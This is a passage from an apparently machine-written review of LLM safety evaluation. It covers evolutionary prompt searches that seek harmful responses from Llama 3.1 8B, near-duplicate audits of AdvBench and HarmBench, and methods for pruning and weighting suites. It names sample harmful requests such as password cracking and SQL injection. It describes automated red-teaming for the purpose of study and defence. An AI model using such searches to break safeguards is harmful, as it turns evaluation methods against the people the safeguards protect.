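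Leader-follower grouping limited the damage from such errors because a false link to a leader adds one prompt to a species, not everything connected to that prompt. Even with entailment, only 6.6% of the prompts it assigned were off-topic, but it left half of the prompts unassigned.

Embeddings can form long chains too. Raising the radius from 0.10 to 0.15 increased the largest species from 14% to 54% of assigned prompts, and a radius of 0.20 increased it to 96%. The low off-topic rate for embeddings with DBSCAN therefore depends on keeping the radius within a narrow range.

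### Matched runs with 2,000 evaluations

Shelar and Desell then ran ten searches of 2,000 evaluations with each combination, and ten more searches without species. Every search started from the same 50 prompts and used Llama 3.1 8B both to write prompts and to answer them. Fitness was now the "illicit" score from OpenAI's moderation tool, so the values cannot be compared with the earlier toxicity scores.

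The main measure was the average fitness of the 50 highest-scoring prompts in each run. The table gives medians over the ten runs.

| Search | Fitness of top 50 | Species | Largest species, share of assigned prompts | Species with a prompt scoring at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leader-follower | 0.69 | 89 | 4% | 2 |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN | 0.80 | 55 | 21% | 3 |
| Entailment, leader-follower | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% | 2 |
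| Entailment, DBSCAN | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% | 1 |
| No species | 0.60 | – | – | – |

DBSCAN had higher median fitness than leader-follower grouping with both distances, but the results varied widely between runs. The estimated advantage was 0.050 with embeddings (95% interval −0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 with entailment (−0.004 to 0.315). Both intervals include zero, so the experiment does not establish that DBSCAN finds more harmful responses. The estimated advantages are smaller than the gaps between the medians in the table, apparently because they compare averages over runs rather than medians.

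Shelar and Desell do not report a corresponding interval for the search without species. That search had the lowest median fitness, but it is unclear from the experiment how much of the difference is due to chance.

The search with entailment and DBSCAN also gives reason to doubt that species explain the gains. In four of its ten runs, all the assigned prompts belonged to one species, which is close to having no species. Yet its median fitness was 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the search without species. Other differences may have mattered more, particularly which prompts could become parents. The leader-follower searches permanently barred archived prompts, about a fifth of the final population, from becoming parents. The DBSCAN search had no archive and excluded prompts only by freezing whole species.

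### Diversity among the highest-scoring prompts

The best prompts became more alike even though the search preserved species. Shelar and Desell measured the average MPNet distance among the top 50 prompts, and it declined in every configuration. Part of this decline was unavoidable, because the top 50 after the first 50 evaluations are all the starting prompts, which came from four varied collections, and any later selection by score is likely to favour some topics over others.

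Neither grouping rule had a consistent advantage in slowing the decline. With embeddings, the top prompts were 0.049 further apart under DBSCAN than under leader-follower grouping (interval −0.025 to 0.122). With entailment, they were 0.023 closer together under DBSCAN (interval −0.113 to 0.066).

Topic counts show a clearer difference. With embeddings and DBSCAN, 21 species had a best prompt scoring between 0.9 and 1.0, and they covered 20 topics. These are presumably totals across all ten runs, since the typical run had only three species with a prompt scoring at least 0.8. If so, different runs mostly found different topics, which supports running a search several times and combining the results.

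With entailment and DBSCAN, 70 unassigned prompts scored in the same range but covered only seven topics. Of the 70 prompts, 34 came from a starting prompt about SQL injection, a way of attacking databases. In one run that Shelar and Desell inspected, the high-scoring prompts included paraphrases of this request and of another about phishing. Entailment had therefore both joined unrelated prompts through chains and left some paraphrases ungrouped. A developer who kept every unassigned prompt as a novel test would have added many near-duplicates to the suite.

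This comparison is between the species from one search and the unassigned prompts from another, so it does not measure the full difference in topic coverage. The topic labels also refer to the 50 starting prompts, so they can show that a search kept many of its original topics but are less suited to detecting a new kind of failure.

### What a species count measures

The 3,139 prompts in the November study formed anywhere from one species to 488, depending on the distance, threshold and grouping rule. The order in which the program processes prompts also matters. With entailment and a minimum of five, incremental DBSCAN found 10 species, while the ordinary version found 13.

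The computing setup can also change the number of species. In June, Shelar and Desell ran ToxSearch-S either as a single process or with several worker processes that wrote and tested prompts in parallel. The median number of species was 19 with a single process, 14 with two workers and 40 with four. All runs used the same number of evaluations and the same grouping thresholds, and peak toxicity did not differ reliably. The workers returned prompts in a different order, so the program updated the species at different times. A developer could therefore roughly double the number of species by using more processors, without finding a more toxic response.

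Within a search, a fall to one or two species can still be a sign that the grouping has stopped separating prompts. The size of the largest species is a clearer sign, since a search could have 50 species and still keep nearly all its prompts in one. But the number of species does not show how many failure types the search has found. In the November study, the typical search with embeddings and DBSCAN ended with 55 species, only three of which contained a prompt scoring at least 0.8.

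Even a high-scoring species may not be a useful safety test. Perspective's toxicity score measures rude or disrespectful language, not whether the target model gave harmful help. In examples from the June study, "How can I avoid providing idiots for students with dyslexia?" scored 0.48, while "How can I crack someone's password to access their accounts?" scored 0.02. A polite, complete answer to the password question could score close to zero. The illicit score used in November is probably closer to what a safety tester wants, but Shelar and Desell did not compare it with independent human judgements.

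ToxSearch also scored each prompt on a single response. If ToxSearch-S does the same, some leaders may keep their position because of one unusually toxic response, much as false successes can occupy cells in a grid.

All three studies of species used Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than the leading systems of 2026, and results on other models may differ considerably. When Shelar and Desell tested 437 elite prompts from ToxSearch on six other small models, average toxicity was 30% to 54% lower than on the original. Some of this drop may have occurred because they selected the prompts for high scores on the original model, and the prompts might also have scored lower there if retested. Two species that look different on Llama could both fail to work on another model or turn out to exploit the same weakness. Before counting species as separate failure types, a developer would need to test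 each species' leader several times on more than one model and have people read the responses.

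## Audits and pruning of existing safety suites

Many testers download a published suite or merge several instead of running a search, and they inherit any repetition in those suites. The number of near-copies found depends heavily on who counts them, and some pruning methods delete items that a safety suite needs.

### Near-copies in AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) checked AdvBench and HarmBench for duplicates. They compared every pair of requests within each set and counted a request as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other reached a threshold, trying thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99. As a baseline, they used equal-sized samples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

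At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's requests were duplicated. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the GSM8K sample. HarmBench is much less repetitive. At 0.85, 16% of its requests were duplicated, compared with 3.5% of the GSM8K sample used for that comparison.

The share of requests counted as duplicates depends heavily on the threshold. In AdvBench, it falls from about 89% at 0.85 to a little over 11% at 0.99, where only almost exact copies count. Golchin and Wetter therefore also asked how high the threshold must be for 85% of a set to count as unique. The threshold is 0.99 for AdvBench and 0.9 for HarmBench, compared with 0.85 and 0.8 for the matching GSM8K samples.

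The comparison with GSM8K is more useful than any single percentage because it applies the same measure to both datasets. It is an imperfect control, though, because part of the gap may come from format: GSM8K's word problems involve different people and objects, while AdvBench's requests are short and reuse stock phrases.

These percentages also overstate how many items a tester could delete. At 0.95, 45% of AdvBench is 234 requests, of which a tester could delete 117 if they form pairs or 233 if they form one large group. A group may also be a chain whose ends are not alike, as happened with DBSCAN, so the 11% of unique requests at 0.85 does not mean that AdvBench contains only 57 different tests.

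Comparing strings of characters finds far fewer near-copies than the audit's measure. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, pooled AdvBench and HarmBench and removed near-copies this way with a threshold of 0.9. This removed 29 of AdvBench's 520 requests, leaving 491. The audit's measure would remove at least four times as many, even at its higher threshold of 0.95.

Golchin and Wetter argue that one response per group of duplicates is enough to judge a model on that request, and that the repetition makes models look safer than they are. Their audit compares texts, not results. Duplicates make a model look safer if it refuses the repeated request, but less safe if it answers. In both cases, the design effect makes the estimate less precise than one from the same number of independent items.

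### Overlap between suites

Safety suites also borrow from one another, so merging them can add duplicates. In *SafetyFlow*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) looked for similar prompts across datasets and reported that about 30% of each of four safety benchmarks was redundant, rising to 40% for AIR-Bench. Some of this redundancy comes from direct copying. For example, SALAD-Bench includes items from two older collections, Do-Not-Answer and ToxicChat.

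These rates describe overlap between suites, so they don't mean that a tester who uses only AIR-Bench wastes 40% of the queries. They also depend on the size of the pool, since a prompt is more likely to have a close match among two million others than among a thousand.

Zhu and colleagues built their suite from a pool of that size. Programs run by language models sorted the prompts into categories, reworded them, translated them into eight languages, and deleted any whose embedding similarity to another prompt exceeded 0.75. A final filter tested the prompts on several models and removed those that every model passed, which left 23,446. The suite would have had 46,534 prompts if near-copies had not been deleted. It would have had 21,368 without the rewording and translation, so the later filters presumably removed most of the reworded versions.

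They also tested how scores change with suite size, using four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and concluded that scores become stable at about 22,500 prompts. The test can't support this conclusion because the smaller suites contained the prompts that had broken the most models. Difficulty therefore rose as size fell, and scores would have changed even without sampling error. Sampling error alone would not require so many prompts. At the average harmful rate of 17% that Zhu and colleagues report, 5,000 independent items give a standard error of about half a percentage point. Using random subsets of each size would have separated the effect of difficulty from sampling error.

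### Pruning by wording and outcomes

Most research on shrinking suites concerns general benchmarks and aims to reproduce the full score with fewer questions. An early example, tinyBenchmarks (Maia Polo et al., 2024), uses item response theory to help pick 100 representative items. This method estimates how hard each item is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.

In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang and colleagues add a filter for redundancy and an evolutionary search. Their method starts from a public leaderboard that records which models answered which items correctly:

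1. Remove weak models, and items on which the models' results hardly vary.
2. For each pair of items, compute the similarity of their embeddings (text redundancy) and the correlation of their outcome vectors (ranking redundancy).
3. Go through the items in their original order and discard any that is too similar to an earlier one on either measure.
4. Search for the subset of k items that best predicts each model's full score.
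5. Estimate how much each item contributes to the predictions, form groups of high, low and random contributors, repeat the search within each group, and continue with the best group.

The two measures in step 2 find different pairs of problems. In GSM8K, the two problems with the most similar text are both about the sizes of the same three lockers. One pair with very similar results has a problem about silver and gold pesos and another about marks in a history test.

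Step 3 can delete too much because the formula, as written, compares each item with all earlier ones, including those already discarded. If the three prompts lie at 0, 0.25 and 0.5 on a line and the limit is 0.3, the program keeps the first, discards the second because it is close to the first, and discards the third because it is close to the second, which leaves nothing near the third. Comparing each item only with those kept so far would keep the third prompt.

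In step 4, each candidate in the population is a whole subset. The program fits a curve that predicts a model's full score from its score on the subset, and subsets with a smaller typical prediction error are fitter. Recombination picks which parent to follow for each item, mutation adds or drops a few items, and the program then restores the number of items to k. This fitness measure doesn't reward variety, so copies lower a subset's fitness only if they make the predictions worse.

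On GSM8K, the typical error with 50 items was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for random selection. With 500 items, it was 0.4, compared with 1.0. On HellaSwag, a set of 10,000 questions about how a text continues, the advantage with 50 items was small, with an error of 2.3 points compared with 2.6.

According to the abstract, 50 HellaSwag items, or 0.5% of the set, keep 95% of models within 5% of their original rank. But in the detailed results, 74% of models stay within 5% and 95% stay within 10%. Keeping every model within 5% took 400 items.

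### Selection on a similarity graph

In *Consistent and Distinctive*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) use only the text of the prompts, so a tester can prune a suite before running any model. They represent each prompt as a node in a graph, with edges between some pairs, and use a solver to look for the maximum independent set, the largest set of nodes with no edge between any two of them.

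To remove copies, the edges should join similar prompts, so that the set can contain at most one prompt from each joined pair. The paper's definition instead joins two prompts if their distance is at least a threshold θ. Suppose three paraphrases lie 0.1 from one another, an unrelated prompt lies 0.8 from all three, and θ is 0.5. The definition joins the unrelated prompt to each paraphrase, so the largest set without an edge contains only the three paraphrases. If the edges joined prompts less than 0.5 apart, the largest such set would contain the unrelated prompt and one paraphrase.

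Kjorvezir and colleagues call their subsets maximally diverse, but they also state that any two selected prompts lie less than θ apart, which fits the definition. The subset sizes fit it too. Under the definition, a higher θ leaves fewer distant pairs to join, so more prompts can stay, and the average size grew from 70 prompts with θ at the 10th percentile of all distances to 593 at the 95th. But a program that used similarity scores instead of distances could produce the same sizes, and it would keep diverse prompts. The code is available only on request. A developer who implements the published definition will keep items that are close together and drop distant ones.

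The subsets' rankings can't be used to tell which version ran. With θ at the 80th percentile, subsets 37% to 45% smaller than the full benchmarks ranked 66 models almost identically, with a mean rank correlation of 0.99. But the models' accuracy on one of the four benchmarks ranged from 17% to 80%, and almost any few hundred questions would show differences that large. The experiments compared four solvers but included no random subsets of the same size.

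The many settings are also open to abuse, since someone could try several encoders and thresholds and publish the subset that favours a particular model. Kjorvezir and colleagues recommend fixing and disclosing all the settings before testing any model.

### How many items a ranking needs

Random subsets are the natural baseline. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, using the results of more than 100 models on 18 benchmarks that combine images and text. For each sample size, they drew 100 random samples of the questions, ranked the models on each sample, and compared that ranking with the one from the full benchmark.

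On average, about half the questions were enough to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. Predicting the scores themselves with an R² of 0.95 took over 90% of the questions. The R² target is stricter, because a correlation of 0.95 corresponds to an R² of only 0.90, but the difference in the number of questions needed is still large.

A benchmark can have more questions than it needs without containing duplicates, although Zhang and colleagues call the surplus questions redundant. Suppose 1,000 questions are independent and the models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. A model's score on a random half typically differs from its full score by at most 1.6 points, so the two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.99. A high correlation therefore shows that the benchmark is more precise than a ranking requires, whether or not its questions duplicate one another.

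Ranking the best 50 models took more questions than ranking the worst 50, because the best models' scores are closer together. On the RealWorldQA benchmark, ranking the best models took nearly 80% of the questions. As models improve, safety suites face the same difficulty. Their users also often care more about the failure rate than the ranking, because even the safest of ten models may be too dangerous to release. A subset tested only on how well it preserves rankings has not been shown to estimate failure rates accurately.

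### Items that every current model passes

An item that every model passes adds the same amount to every score, so deleting it cannot change the ranking. Pruning to preserve rankings can therefore remove such items, even though a new model may fail them.

In the restaurant example, none of the four models failed item 1, the plain question about the soup recipe. Suppose the next model, trained to be more helpful, answers plain questions but refuses requests that claim authority or use a fictional framing. Item 1 is then the only one of the three recipe items it fails. Similarly, suppose no current model fails 300 of the items in a 1,000-item suite, but a later model fails 60 of them. A suite pruned of those 300 items would miss all 60 failures, which account for 6 percentage points of the model's failure rate on the full suite.

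Wang and colleagues remove these items in their first step, along with those that every model fails. Zhu and colleagues remove them because, they argue, existing safeguards easily detect simple requests such as how to make a bomb. This filter makes their suite much better at separating current models. The safest and least safe models are 33 percentage points apart, compared with 13 on the unfiltered set of 69,436 prompts. The filter also raises every model's failure rate, because it mostly discards prompts that models pass.

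Running 46,000 prompts that every model is likely to refuse uses up queries that could go to prompts with less predictable results. This is a good reason to prune those prompts from routine comparisons, but not to discard them entirely.

There is also little evidence that pruned suites work for later models. Wang and colleagues tested their subsets on a held-out random tenth of the models from each score band of the same leaderboard, so the test models resembled those used for selection. A harder test would choose items using older models and predict the scores of newer ones. Kjorvezir and colleagues cite a warning by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2026) that predictions from subsets get worse for the strongest models, and add that heavy pruning may drop rare cases that matter most in safety testing.

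A developer can keep the deleted items in reserve, run them once on each new model, and report the results separately. A failure on one of these items suggests that the new model has lost a protection that all its predecessors had.

### Refusal labels under repeated sampling

Pruning by outcome also assumes that a model passes or fails a given item consistently. Larsen tested this assumption with the 876 requests left in the pooled AdvBench and HarmBench set. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

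Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. Much of this variation involved the partial compliance label. Counting partial compliance as compliance reduced the average from 25% to 18%, and counting it as refusal reduced the average to 11%. At the lowest temperature, 5% to 12% of requests changed label between seeds, compared with 13% to 24% at the highest.

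The judge caused some of the changes. For 154 requests, one model gave identical responses with all five seeds at the lowest temperature, but the judge labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. Larger models may also be more consistent than the four in the study.

When a model's pass/fail result on a prompt varies between runs, duplicate prompts are hard to detect by comparing results. Suppose half of a group of models fail a prompt 80% of the time and the other half fail it 20% of the time. If a tester runs this prompt twice on every model, the two sets of results have an expected correlation of only about 0.36. If the tester instead collects ten responses per model in each run and compares failure rates, the correlation rises to about 0.85, so a filter that flags only correlations above 0.9 would still miss the duplicate.

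Collecting only one response per model also makes it less reliable to filter out items that no model fails. An item that each of ten models fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of producing no failures and being deleted. With ten responses from each model, that chance falls to 0.6%.

Larsen calculated how many of the 20 responses a tester needs to recover their majority label. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched it 92.5% of the time, three matched it 95.1% and ten matched it 97.8%. These figures pool responses from all four temperatures. At the lowest temperature alone, a single response matched the majority label of five 98.7% of the time.

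One argument for leaving some repetition in a suite is that results are less stable without it. *HarmLevelBench* (2024) criticises a pruned version of AdvBench for having almost one query per topic, which makes it more sensitive to noise. Running each query several times would average out the randomness of the responses but would not show whether the result depends on the query's wording.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) first deletes prompts that overlap too much in wording with others of the same harm and task type. For each prompt whose purpose could be harmless or harmful, it then adds four paraphrases to test whether a model responds consistently. Since the groups of paraphrases are known, a tester can count each group once when estimating a failure rate.

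### Estimating a failure rate from a spread suite

Even a suite without copies or noise does not estimate how often a model fails in use, because diversity-preserving selection spreads items evenly over niches and users' requests are spread unevenly. Suppose 95% of requests fall in one niche, where the model fails 2% of the time, and 5% fall in another, where it fails 40% of the time. A suite with equal numbers of items from each niche would give a failure rate of (2% + 40%)/2 = 21%, but the rate in use would be 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%.

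Although Kjorvezir and colleagues describe giving each domain in a benchmark an equal share as a correction of bias, equal shares are also a choice of weights, and they match actual use only by coincidence.

The choice of weights can reverse a comparison between models. Zhu and colleagues average the failure rates of seven categories equally, although the largest has 7,552 prompts and the smallest 1,069. On that average, GLM-4-9B looks safer than Moonlight-16B, with a failure rate of 30.5% against 33.4%. Weighting every prompt equally changes the rates to 34.3% for GLM and 30.2% for Moonlight. Neither weighting is based on usage data.

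A tester who has such data can repair the estimate by weighting each niche by its share of use:

$$\hat p = \sum_h w_h\,\hat p_h, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\sum_h w_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}$$

Here w_h is the share of requests in niche h, p̂_h is the failure rate among the suite's items in that niche, and n_h is the number of those items. With 50 independent items in each of the two niches, the standard error of the estimated overall failure rate is 1.9 percentage points, the same as for 100 requests drawn at random from actual use. The spread suite measures the rare niche much more precisely. A random sample of 100 would contain about five requests from that niche, so the estimate of its 40% failure rate would have a standard error of 22 points, compared with 7 points for 50 items. A weighted spread suite can therefore both find rare failures and estimate the overall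 rate.

The weights usually come from a sample of real requests sorted into the same niches as the suite. Mistakes in the small shares matter most. If the rare niche accounts for 10% of use instead of 5%, the failure rate is 5.8% instead of 3.9%. Past use also predicts attacks poorly, because attackers will send more requests of a kind once they learn that it works. For attacks, a tester can only state an assumed mix and report how the estimated failure rate changes as that mix changes.

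Weights also correct only the balance between niches. The items within each niche still have to represent the requests that users send there. Weights therefore can't correct a suite that a search built from its own successes or, to a lesser degree, one like SafetyFlow's, which keeps only prompts that at least one model failed. To estimate a rate, the tester can use the niches the search found but has to draw new requests within each one, without selecting them by outcome.
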